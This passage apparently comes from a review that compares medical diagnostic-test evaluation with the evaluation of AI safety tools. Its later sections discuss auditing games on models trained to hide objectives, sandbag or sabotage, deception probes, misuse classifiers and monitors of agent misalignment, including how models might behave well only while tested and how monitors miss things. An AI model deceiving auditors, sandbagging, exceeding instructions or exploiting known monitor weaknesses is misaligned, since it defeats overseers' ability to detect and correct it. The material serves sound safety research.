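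The results for illness and complications are more encouraging. Of 63 trials, 11 found a significant difference, compared with about three expected by chance, and all 11 favoured the new strategy. But six of the 11 counted hospital discharges or procedures such as chest operations, emergency caesareans and stomach pumping. Avoiding a futile chest operation clearly benefits the patient, but whether an earlier discharge does depends on how the patient fares at home.

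Only 17 of the 103 trials fixed in advance what doctors in both groups should do with each result. In the rest, a finding of no benefit might mean that the test was uninformative, that doctors ignored it, or that the treatment did not work.

The trials had other weaknesses. In *Test-treatment RCTs are susceptible to bias*, Ferrante di Ruffano, Dinnes and colleagues (2017) reviewed a different set of 103 trials, published from 2004 to 2007, and judged 101 to be at risk of bias. Only four kept the treating clinicians from knowing which test a patient had received, which is hard to do when clinicians have to act on the result. In 38 trials, the main outcome was a step in the process of care, such as a treatment decision or its timing, rather than the patient's health.

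Measuring changes in care instead of changes in health would matter little if the first reliably led to the second. Siontis and colleagues (2014), in *Diagnostic tests often fail to lead to changes in patient outcomes*, checked whether it does. In 140 randomised trials containing 153 comparisons between diagnostic strategies, they found that patients did significantly better in 28 comparisons (18%). They then asked whether the tests that changed care the most also helped patients the most.

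They found almost no relationship between a test's effect on patients and its effect on the use of treatments or further tests. The correlation was 0.18 for treatments, which means that one effect accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other, and 0.05 for further tests. The effects also agreed in direction and significance about as often as they would by chance. The correlation between a test's effect on patients and its accuracy was −0.24, but this deserves little weight because the P value of 0.51 implies, under the standard formula, that only about ten comparisons had the necessary data.

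### How tests affect patients without being more accurate

Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks (2015), in *Test-treatment RCTs are sheep in wolves' clothing*, replied that Siontis and colleagues had wrongly assumed that tests improve health only by being more accurate. Tests can also affect patients through the procedure itself, through the speed of the result, and through what patients and doctors come to believe. Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing the value of diagnostic tests*, give examples of each:

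- **The procedure.** To see whether breast cancer has spread, surgeons can remove one or a few key lymph nodes instead of clearing the armpit. Patients then have much less swelling and numbness in the arm.
- **Speed.** A rapid test of which antibiotics would work gave results 2.8 days sooner for patients with pneumonia caught on a ventilator. They had fewer days of fever and spent less time on the ventilator.
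- **Beliefs.** Patients with lower back pain who had an X-ray reported more pain and poorer health than those who only saw a doctor. The X-ray may have shown them harmless abnormalities that they took to be the cause.

A faster result helps only if someone acts on it. When doctors got a quick genetic test for the cause of chest infections, they preferred to wait for the slower bacterial results, so patients were not treated any sooner.

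Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks also objected to judging a test by the number of tests and treatments that follow it. A better test can improve health without changing the number of treatments, because doctors give them to the right patients. A worse test can lead to more follow-up tests because doctors don't trust it. In one trial, emergency doctors examined injured patients with bedside ultrasound. These patients had fewer CT scans and fewer serious complications, but having fewer scans probably had little to do with their recovery. They reached the operating theatre in 57 minutes on average, compared with 166 minutes for patients who didn't have the ultrasound.

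They also explain why so many trials find nothing. Suppose 20% of patients have a disease and a new test finds an extra 20% of those cases. Only 4% of patients will get different treatment because of the new test. If that treatment cuts their risk of a bad outcome from 20% to 10%, the difference across the whole group is 0.4 percentage points. Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks estimate that such a trial needs 25 times as many patients as a trial of the treatment alone. The real figure may be higher, because the other 96% also have good and bad outcomes that obscure the difference. One solution is to give everyone both tests and randomise only the patients whose results disagree, a design studied in *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate*.

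These objections weaken the case that tests rarely help, since many of the trials could not have detected a benefit. But they don't make the number of changed decisions a better measure. If a test can help patients without raising that number, and can raise it without helping anyone, the number alone is weak evidence of benefit.

Two trials of PET scans in lung cancer show how much a test's effect depends on the people who receive the result. In the trial that El Dib and colleagues singled out for its effect on deaths, PET also cut the share of patients who had a futile chest operation from 41% to 21%. In the other, described by Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues in 2012, PET correctly identified patients whom surgery could not help, but just as many had the operation. Surgeons there still wanted to confirm the scan by their usual methods, and strongly preferred to operate on patients at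 that stage of the disease. The researchers could tell that the test was not at fault only because they had recorded decisions as well as outcomes.

Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks advise caution before starting a trial of a test. In many cases they prefer to build a model that links separate evidence on each way the test could affect patients. This is close to the GRADE approach and has the same weakness, which is that the model can be no better than the evidence for its most doubtful step.

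### Changed care as a surrogate

Changes in treatment come just below patient health on Fryback and Thornbury's ladder. Staub, Lord and colleagues (2012), in *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes*, argue that a change in patient management (the treatments and further tests a doctor orders) can stand in for better health only on two assumptions. The first is that the new test is more accurate, so that the changes follow from correct results. The second is that the changes make patients healthier.

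Breast MRI meets the first assumption better than the second. In women already diagnosed with breast cancer, MRI finds additional tumours that conventional imaging misses, and some of these women then have more extensive surgery. MRI would therefore have been rated a success if judged only by how often it changed operations. The extra surgery might control the cancer better, but Staub and colleagues found no trial showing that it did. MRI also raises false alarms, which lead to more biopsies and sometimes to the needless removal of a breast. A randomised trial found that adding MRI did not reduce repeat operations, although supporters had hoped better images would help surgeons remove all of the cancer the first time.

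PET scans for cancer raise a different problem, because they may have changed decisions less than they seemed to. In a US registry, doctors recorded their plans before and after the scan. The scan changed the decision about whether to treat in more than a third of patients, and might have made up to three quarters of planned biopsies unnecessary. But these were plans, not the care patients received. A doctor who knows a scan is coming can write down "surgery" without the caution that a real decision would require, which makes the change look larger than it is. The registry also did not show that patients lived longer or better under the revised plans.

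A test can affect patients without changing their care. In a randomised trial of MRI and CT for back pain, scans made doctors significantly more confident in their diagnoses but did not change their treatment plans. Patients who had scans still did slightly better, which researchers attributed to reassurance. In the X-ray trial, by contrast, patients felt worse. It is hard to predict from a scan's accuracy or the treatment plan how the scan will affect a patient's beliefs.

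Staub and colleagues recommend that researchers state in advance what each result should change and why patients would benefit. They also recommend reporting changes separately for positive and negative results, because a total doesn't show whether the changes depended on the result. Where possible, they recommend randomising patients and recording the care each patient actually receives.

A change in patient care is more convincing evidence of benefit when researchers also check for harm. *Systematic review of the effects of care...* (Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues, 2017) examined 27 randomised trials of formulas that estimate the chance of a disease or recommend what to do about it. In most of the trials, the main outcome was a clinical decision. In three trials on suspected pneumonia, doctors who used the formulas prescribed fewer antibiotics, with no apparent harm to their patients.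 Since unnecessary antibiotics have known side effects, this is reasonable evidence of benefit even without a measured improvement in health.

### What carries over to AI, and what does not

GRADE's practice of rating each link separately suits AI safety tools well. Suppose a deception detector flags a model and the developer retrains the model because of the flag. The detector may be accurate, but retraining might either remove the deception or only teach the model to hide it from the detector. If nobody knows which, the evidence for the whole chain is weak, even if the detector's AUROC is close to 1. The exception for replacement tests also applies to AI safety tools. If a new probe flags the same prompts as a slower classifier and costs less to run, a developer can adopt it on accuracy and cost alone.

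Randomised trials are harder to apply to AI safety tools. Medical trials with hundreds of patients were often too small, whereas a developer releases only a few major models a year, each different from the last. Medical tests and treatments can also change while researchers are still following their patients (Mallett, Taylor and Batnagar, 2020, *Measuring the impact of diagnostic tests on patient management decisions*), and AI models and safeguards change much faster.

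There are enough individual requests to randomise, but a new tool would change the outcome of very few of them. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack and a new probe catches an extra 20% of attacks, it stops one additional attack in every 50,000 prompts. Even then, the developer would know only that it had blocked a request, not whether the attacker got the same help elsewhere.

Deception also has no agreed reference standard. Angiography is imperfect, but cardiologists broadly accept it as a way to settle who has coronary disease. Researchers studying deception often rely on a language-model judge, which can be wrong in the same cases as the detector. They can instead train a model to deceive, so that they know the right answer. But that model may be much easier to recognise than one that learned to deceive in ordinary training, just as severe cases are easier to tell from healthy volunteers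 than from patients whose diagnosis is in doubt. Tests of capability have a more reliable reference standard, because evaluators can often check whether attack code works.

The outcomes also differ. A trial of a heart test can count heart attacks because they are common enough and each one happens to a single patient. The worst harms from AI would be rare and could affect many people at once, so nobody can wait for enough of them to compare two safety tools. A developer has to rely on lesser incidents as surrogates. The harm from AI may also fall mostly on outsiders, whereas a patient bears most of the consequences of a mistaken test.

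Finally, an AI model may react to being tested. Patients react too, as the back-pain trials showed, but a scan does not change a tumour. A model that recognises an evaluation might behave well until the evaluation ends, and the test would miss the models it was meant to catch. The nearest medical equivalent is probably a patient who hides heavy drinking from a doctor. The doctor can order a blood test, which is harder to fake than an answer, and researchers hope that a model's activations will be similarly hard to fake. Whether they are must be checked again for each new model, particularly if its developer has used the probe's scores in training.

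## Experiments on whether interpretability tools improve an auditor's conclusions

Developers release too few models for a randomised trial of a safety tool. But in an experiment called an auditing game, researchers can build as many faulty models as they like and vary the tools they give the auditor who looks for the fault. Most of the tools tested are interpretability tools, which are meant to explain a model's behaviour from its activations. Because the researchers know what is wrong with each model, they can tell whether a tool changed the auditor's conclusion and whether the new conclusion was right. Most of these experiments are therefore on the third rung of the ladder, where a result changes someone's view of the risk.

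### How an auditing game works

Researchers train a model to behave in a particular way, such as flattering every user, and usually also train it to deny doing so. They give the model to auditors who know that something may be wrong but not what. Some auditors can only chat with the model, while others also get a tool. Each auditor names the behaviour they suspect, and the researchers compare that answer with the behaviour they trained. The tool's contribution is the difference in success between auditors with and without it.

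Samuel Marks and colleagues set the pattern for these experiments in 2025 with *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores from a reward model, the program that grades a model's answers during training, and to hide this aim. Three of four human teams found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to compare tools, and a team can audit a model only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. AI auditors can repeat an audit without remembering earlier attempts. One of the agents in Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (July 2025) found seven of ten planted behaviours.

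A fair test of auditors needs harmless models as well as faulty ones, because an auditor who accuses every model will catch every faulty one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a human team five models, three of them harmless, and asked it to identify which were sandbagging, or hiding an ability during a test. The team classified one of the five correctly and accused all three harmless models. The researchers had given the harmless models odd habits, such as using double negatives, which triggered the team's deception probes. When the team could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

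*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result from the methods Anthropic uses before a release. A person working with an AI agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so they were much easier to catch.

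### AuditBench and the gap between tool and auditor

AuditBench, first published in February 2026, compares ordinary chat with twelve auditing tools on models with hidden behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The behaviours include favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy and casting doubt on proposals to regulate AI. The researchers trained four versions of the model for each behaviour, 56 in total. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. Within each half, the researchers trained some models on examples of evasive answers and gave the others a stronger form of training that also penalised confessions.

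The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it submitted ten guesses, and a second model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every model with every set-up. They later found a fault in the training data for the models with the stronger training, retrained the affected ones and repeated the experiments, so these figures come from the revised paper:

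| Added to ordinary chat | What the auditor can do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ask questions and set instructions | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | Have the target continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| User simulation, with a helper | Have the target write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Forced openings, with a helper | Choose the first words of many of the target's answers | 51.6% |
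| Any of these three without a helper | Do the same by hand | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | Read conversations from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Push the target's activations in a direction linked to honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box tools, which use only the model's input and output text. The helper is another language model that writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them and returns the answers. The auditor could have done this itself but seldom did, so the same tools were useless without the helper.

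The planting method also favoured these tools. Models that had learned from documents tended to reveal what had been planted when asked to continue a document, and text completion with a helper succeeded on more than 80% of them. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess, nine of the twelve tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

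Five of the tools were white-box tools, which read or alter the model's activations. They included honesty steering and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of features and labels each with a topic. They also included an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and a logit lens, which converts activations from partway through the model into likely next words. The white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and only mildly trained not to confess. They made little difference on the matching models trained on conversations, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models trained more strongly not to confess.

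White-box tools sometimes found what chat alone missed. In one of the models that opposed AI regulation, the auditor found the behaviour in one run out of 16 with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. Even for this model, two of the black-box tools did slightly better, finding it in 15 runs each.

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored each tool's output on its own by asking a judge who already knew the planted behaviour whether the output contained strong evidence of it. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the auditor. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

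- **The auditor does not use the tool.** In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it.
- **The tool distracts the auditor.** Honesty steering led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the auditor chased them. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents without them, and half used those questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised.
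- **The auditor misreads good evidence.** One model cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent went on to ask generic questions about puzzles and code.

Recognising evidence for a known answer is easier than working out the answer from the evidence. The accuracy of a tool's output is therefore a poor guide to how much the tool will help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. The surgeons who operated despite a correct PET scan also failed to use accurate information, but they disagreed with it, whereas the AI agents mostly failed to understand it. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that a helper may matter less as agents improve.

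AuditBench's scoring is also weak because it ignores false accusations, which were the main problem for the human team looking for sandbagging. An agent can make ten guesses and lose nothing if nine are wrong, and the benchmark has no harmless models. The score therefore measures something like sensitivity. A developer who received ten suspicions about a model would still have to find out which, if any, were true.

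### What plain questioning would reveal

An auditor with a white-box tool may succeed only because the model's own answers in conversation reveal what the auditor is looking for. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (April 2026) controlled for this in *Pando* by deciding in advance how truthfully each model would explain itself. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car based on ten facts about it, and the rule uses one to four of them. A third of the models learned to give the true reason for their answers, a third learned to give a false reason, and a third learned no explanation.

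The auditor saw ten of the model's decisions and, in most set-ups, the output of one tool. GPT-5.1 worked out a rule from this material, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to 90 new cases. The score was how often GPT-4.1's predictions matched the model's answers.

| Added to the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
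| The model's stated reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When a model explained itself truthfully, asking it why worked better than any tool. When it gave no reason or a false one, only gradient-based tools helped. These estimate how much the model's answer depends on each fact, and relevance patching worked best. The other white-box tools mostly detected which facts were in the prompt, whether or not those facts affected the model's answer.

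Pando also reaches the third rung, and it shows a version of the tool-to-agent gap even with its best tool. For rules that used four facts, relevance patching raised the auditor's score for naming the right facts from 34 to 57 out of 100. Its prediction accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%, because the auditor still had to work out the cut-offs and how the facts combined. Judging relevance patching by whether it pointed to the right facts would greatly overstate its usefulness.

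### How the planting changes the audit

AuditBench and Pando both depend on artificial faults, and the way researchers plant a fault can determine whether a tool finds it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small models, one of which was bringing up submarines in any military discussion. A model with a planted behaviour is called a "model organism". They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that each quirk appeared about equally often, but white-box tools still revealed the quirks far more easily in some versions than in others. The quirks were often harder to find when the researchers worked them into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a real fault would arise than adding them afterwards. This experiment is close to the second rung, since it mostly scores what the tools reveal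 and doesn't let an auditor investigate further.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point to a different problem in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, published in October: planting a behaviour can damage the rest of the model. They tested 80 of the Pando models that had learned no explanation. These kept 86% of the original model's score for general conversation, but only 47% of its score for how natural the written reasoning looked. Some were so tuned to giving one-word answers that they produced nothing when asked for a reason. Pando therefore probably understates what an auditor could learn by questioning an undamaged model.

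Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 models with a gentler method and ran the tools again. The logit lens improved most on the models that had regained the most general ability. More realistic models made this tool look better, although Szablewski and colleagues had found that more realistic training often made tools look worse. Because the effect can go either way, there is no simple way to correct the published scores.

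The same researchers also audited 163 models with planted medical biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. All three white-box tools helped the AI auditor find the racial bias. For a bias towards aggressive treatment of young patients, steering lowered the auditor's score by 0.21 on a scale of 1 to 5. Auditors without white-box tools did best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). A white-box tool revealed more about the racial bias in more capable models, but less about a gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability. These relationships are all correlations, so something else about the training may explain them.

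### Behaviours that nobody planted

Developers want tools that work on faults they did not plant. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tested three white-box tools on behaviours that had arisen on their own. An AI investigator read thousands of ordinary conversations, picked out surprising answers, and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 answers.

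The researchers then gave the conversation and a proposed edit to a predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some predictors had only this information, and others could also consult an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences. None of the tools improved the predictions. This was also true with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night looking for better prompts and settings for each tool.

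The tools improved some of the predictor's answers, but irrelevant or misleading output made others worse by about as much. A researcher who counted changed conclusions would have found an effect, even though the conclusions were no better overall.

Karvonen and colleagues think that planted behaviours are easier for auditors because they leave an out-of-place concept in the activations. For example, a model with a secret word may have that word active when nobody has mentioned it, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong. By contrast, the cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt. The tools' descriptions nearly always included the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions made the causal link explicit in 0.6% of cases.

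Defenders of these tools can reply that the tools are meant to suggest ideas, which people then check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases where a natural-language autoencoder had led researchers to an explanation. In one, a model answered an English question in Russian because someone had translated the questions in its training data into English but left the answers in Russian. Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone. But four cases is a small sample, and it is easier to call an explanation guessable once somebody has found it.

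The test is also limited because anyone who can edit the prompt can find out what the edit does without a tool, and nobody knows how well a perfect tool could predict the result. Developers most need help with questions they can't check this way, such as whether a model is behaving well because it has recognised a test. If a tool fails to predict the effects of prompt edits, that is evidence that it would also fail on these harder questions, but not proof.

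### Reports that cite the wrong evidence

Officials and executives are more likely to read an audit report than the output of a sparse autoencoder. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, write reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies, changing only the evidence it was given. The model had to identify what each passage required and cite its evidence. Some reports drew on key sentences from the passage, some on white-box readings taken from Gemma 2 2B as it processed the passage, and some on both. In a shuffled control, the white-box readings came from a different passage, and the report-writing model was not told.

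Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5. Reports based on white-box evidence cited 10.1 items on average, compared with 3.9 for reports based on key sentences. They were about as correct, but scored lower for tying claims to the text (3.25 compared with 4.52) and for usefulness (4.00 compared with 4.68). Reports based on both kinds of evidence scored highest for usefulness, at 4.92. However, the combined evidence was about seven times as large as the key sentences alone, so the gain may have come from the amount of material.

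The shuffled readings lowered the quality of the reports, but the writer cited them almost as often as the real ones, at 9.7 items per report. It used 96% of the sparse-autoencoder labels that came from the wrong passage and 93% of those that came from the right one. The report was still largely correct in 39 of the 60 cases, because the writer could read the passage, and only three of those 39 reports warned that any evidence was weak. A reader who checked only the conclusions would not have noticed that the citations were irrelevant.

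Yoo's experiment reaches the third rung because it measures what a report concludes, but nobody acts on the report. The readings also show how a small model represents a legal text, which is very different from evidence that a model is dangerous, and a stronger writer might have noticed that the readings had been switched. Still, the shuffled control is easy to run and would suit other kinds of audit. If a report cites white-box evidence just as confidently when the evidence comes from another case, the citations are no reason to trust the report.

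### From a conclusion to a decision

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, September 2026) introduced SAFE, a benchmark that scores an AI model's decisions when it is in charge of launching a system, such as one that screens for financial fraud. The model can deploy the system at once or first inspect a safety report. If it inspects the report, it learns what is wrong and can then halt, go ahead or fix part of the problem. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and halting earns nothing. SAFE therefore reaches the fourth rung, but only in simulation, and Tafveez chose which decision counts as right for each finding.

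The models differed widely in how often they inspected the report. When it was readily available, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it 96% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 72%, GPT-5.5 68% and o3, an older OpenAI model, 48%. They inspected it much more often when the possible problem was serious. o3's inspection rate rose from 15% for negligible problems to 89% for the worst.

The models responded much less to how likely a problem was, which is hard to reconcile with the value of information. If every problem led to a failure, inspecting first would save, on average, 150 points times the chance of a problem. This comes to 15 points at a 10% chance and 105 at a 70% chance, so spending 30 points on a report would be worthwhile only at the higher chance. Yet raising the chance from 10% to 70% increased the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points. Minor problems might not cause a failure, which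 would make the probability matter less, but the models' stated reasons were almost entirely about expected value.

Cost reduced inspection more. In a further test on 50 scenarios, all four models always inspected when the evidence was free. At a price of 60 points, the rate fell to 72% for Opus 4.8, about a third for GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and 18% for o3. Tafveez had picked some of these scenarios because the models had tended not to inspect in them, so the rates would probably be higher elsewhere. When the evidence was free but looking could lead to a duty to fix the problem and a delayed or cancelled launch, o3 inspected only 40% of the time. With the duty but no threat of cancellation, it inspected 86%. An accurate test doesn't help a decision-maker who avoids it because it might stop a launch.

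When models did look and the finding called for a halt, both Claude models always halted, GPT-5.5 halted in 94% of cases and o3 in 88%. However, SAFE states each finding in plain words, so the models never had to interpret a tool's raw output, which is where the auditors in AuditBench went wrong. When GPT-5.5 and o3 chose a partial fix, a classifier judged that they proposed only a vague remedy in more than 90% of cases, though its labels are approximate. A vague remedy would still count as a changed decision, even if nobody fixed the problem.

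## Detectors that act on live traffic

The models in Tafveez's simulations could leave a safety report unread. A detector that screens live requests is harder to ignore, because software runs it and applies a fixed rule to its score. It changes decisions many times a day. The developer can count these changes, and can run the same requests with the screen switched off to see what would have happened without it.

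Blocking a prompt changes nothing if the model would have refused it anyway. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives refusal rates for a set of prompts written to extract forbidden help with hacking. Without any screen, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, refused 59% of them, and Astra refused 91.5%. So a screen could change the outcome of up to 41 of every 100 prompts on the older model, but only eight or nine on Astra. A screen of the same accuracy is therefore worth less on a model that already refuses most of what the screen would catch.

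### How the screens work

A developer could have a second language model check every exchange. Kramár and colleagues point out that an equally capable second model might double the cost of the service. Google DeepMind's probes avoid nearly all of that cost. The probe the researchers selected takes a weighted average of the scores in each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so a short passage counts as much in a long prompt as in a short one.

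Kramár and colleagues also tested the design in which a probe passes only its uncertain cases to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, one version made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars on these comparisons are wide. The researchers say their findings informed Google DeepMind's deployment of probes in user-facing Gemini products, but the deployed probes may differ from those in the paper.

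Anthropic's first system had one classifier for what users typed and another for what the model wrote. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper that introduced the system, reports that the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, the company's chatbot service, or about 19 changed decisions. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a sample of that size would probably contain none or one, and nearly all of the 19 extra refusals would be mistakes.

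The later system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) starts with a linear probe. Its second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier that judges the question and answer together. Anthropic measured the refusal rate on real traffic in the first week after deployment. Anthropic also measured how well the system resisted attack by counting the serious weaknesses that human testers found per thousand queries. A developer needs both numbers, since testers would find no such weaknesses in a system that refused everything.

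OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage screen applied to all conversations with Astra. A fast classifier first flags those about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A language model trained for the purpose then assigns the response to a threat category and blocks it if the risk is high. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the model's activations as it writes. If they indicate that harmful content may be coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check determines whether the answer is harmful. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to retrain these classifiers for each one, and an accuracy figure for one model can't be carried over to the next.

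### What a second stage adds

Suppose that 100 requests in a million are harmful, and that a first-stage screen has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A second stage checks everything the first one flags, with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. If the two stages err independently, the results are:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
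| Flagged by the first stage | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| Flagged by both stages | about 85 | about 20 | 81% |

The second stage, which is expensive to run, handles only about 1,090 of every million requests. It misses four or five of the harmful requests and clears nearly all of the first stage's false alarms.

Whether 8% is good enough depends on what happens to a flagged request. Under the action-threshold rule, acting on a first-stage flag is justified if a mistake does less than about one eleventh as much harm as a correct action does good. A pause of a second or two easily meets that test. After both stages, acting is justified even if a mistake does up to four times as much harm as a correct action does good. That may justify blocking an answer but not banning a customer. OpenAI calls action against whole accounts "a coarse tool" because some valuable defensive work will trigger its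 systems.

The two stages may make the same mistakes, such as flagging a harmless question about malware. If the second stage wrongly confirmed 30% of the first stage's false alarms instead of 2%, about 300 harmless requests would remain flagged, and the share of final flags that are real would fall from 81% to 22%. OpenAI tries to avoid shared mistakes in biology by training the model's own refusals separately from its classifiers.

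Stronger safeguards can also refuse more harmless requests along with more harmful ones. SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested Astra's biology safeguards and found that they refused 82.9% of the requests it had marked for refusal, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. If one biology request in 100 were harmful, the new safeguards would refuse about 22 more harmless requests for each additional harmful request they refused. That could be a good trade if the harmful request might contribute to a pandemic, but a poor one if it came from a curious student who could do nothing with the answer.

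### Monitoring Astra as it works

These screens are mainly for catching people who misuse a model. When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, it added a monitor for misalignment, meaning harmful or unauthorised action by the model itself. The monitor analyses the agent's actions, the conversation, and the chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes before it answers). OpenAI designed it to detect agents that exceed their instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data without permission or making destructive changes that the user didn't request.

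The monitor runs while the agent works, so the agent can do harm before the monitor stops it. If the monitor detects a potentially serious problem, it can pause or end the task. Users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may be able to review what the agent did and let it continue. OpenAI warns that the system may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

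Users can reverse a monitor's pause by resuming the task, perhaps within a minute, so the number of pauses overstates the monitor's lasting effect. The share of pauses that users reverse would be only a rough guide to the false-alarm rate, because a user might approve a harmful action without understanding it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar system that the company uses on its own research. Activation classifiers run on every token the model produces and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a low threshold for action, because the activity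 stops when the evidence is unclear.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the models being monitored. A company spokesperson said that this figure reflects internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says only that monitoring customers' agents comes "with significant compute cost". At 20%, monitoring $10 million worth of computing costs $2 million. To be worth that, it would have to do something like cut the chance of a $100 million incident by two percentage points.

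OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of runs over five months, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by staff, and no real conversation triggered the highest alert. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. This is useful evidence that the monitor catches problems, but only problems that a person could notice.

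A fall in a monitor's alerts might mean better behaviour, weaker detection or both. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI hopes that future models will never trigger these safeguards. However, OpenAI also found that Astra's chain of thought gives a monitor less information than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so weaker detection might explain some of the drop. Better behaviour would also make each alert less reliable. In the two-stage example, halving the number of harmful cases lowers the share of real ones among the final flags from 81% to 68%, although neither stage has become less accurate.

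### Matching a deception probe to a decision

Developers who want a deception probe for live use have to decide what sort of deception it should detect. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested whether one probe could detect every sort. They trained linear probes on the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B as it processed simple factual statements. The model was instructed to be honest in half of the examples and to deceive in the other half, and the probes learned to distinguish the two instructions.

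The wording of those instructions mattered much more than anything else the researchers varied. Across 2,000 probes it accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer and the choice of training facts accounted for less than 3% each. The researchers therefore wrote instructions for particular types of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten sets of honest and deceptive answers. These are some of the AUROC scores:

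| Test | General probe | Best matched probe |
|---|---|---|
| Lying when told to, in a game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Spreading disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Hiding an ability during a test | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying under pressure about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten tests | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The best single probe for all ten tests averaged 0.721, only 0.032 more than the general probe. Matching the probe to the type of deception raised the average by 0.108. The 0.108 gain is an upper bound, because the researchers chose the best probe for each test after seeing the results, and the best of many probes will look good partly by luck. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that a developer who knows the type of deception could achieve similar gains by choosing a probe in advance.

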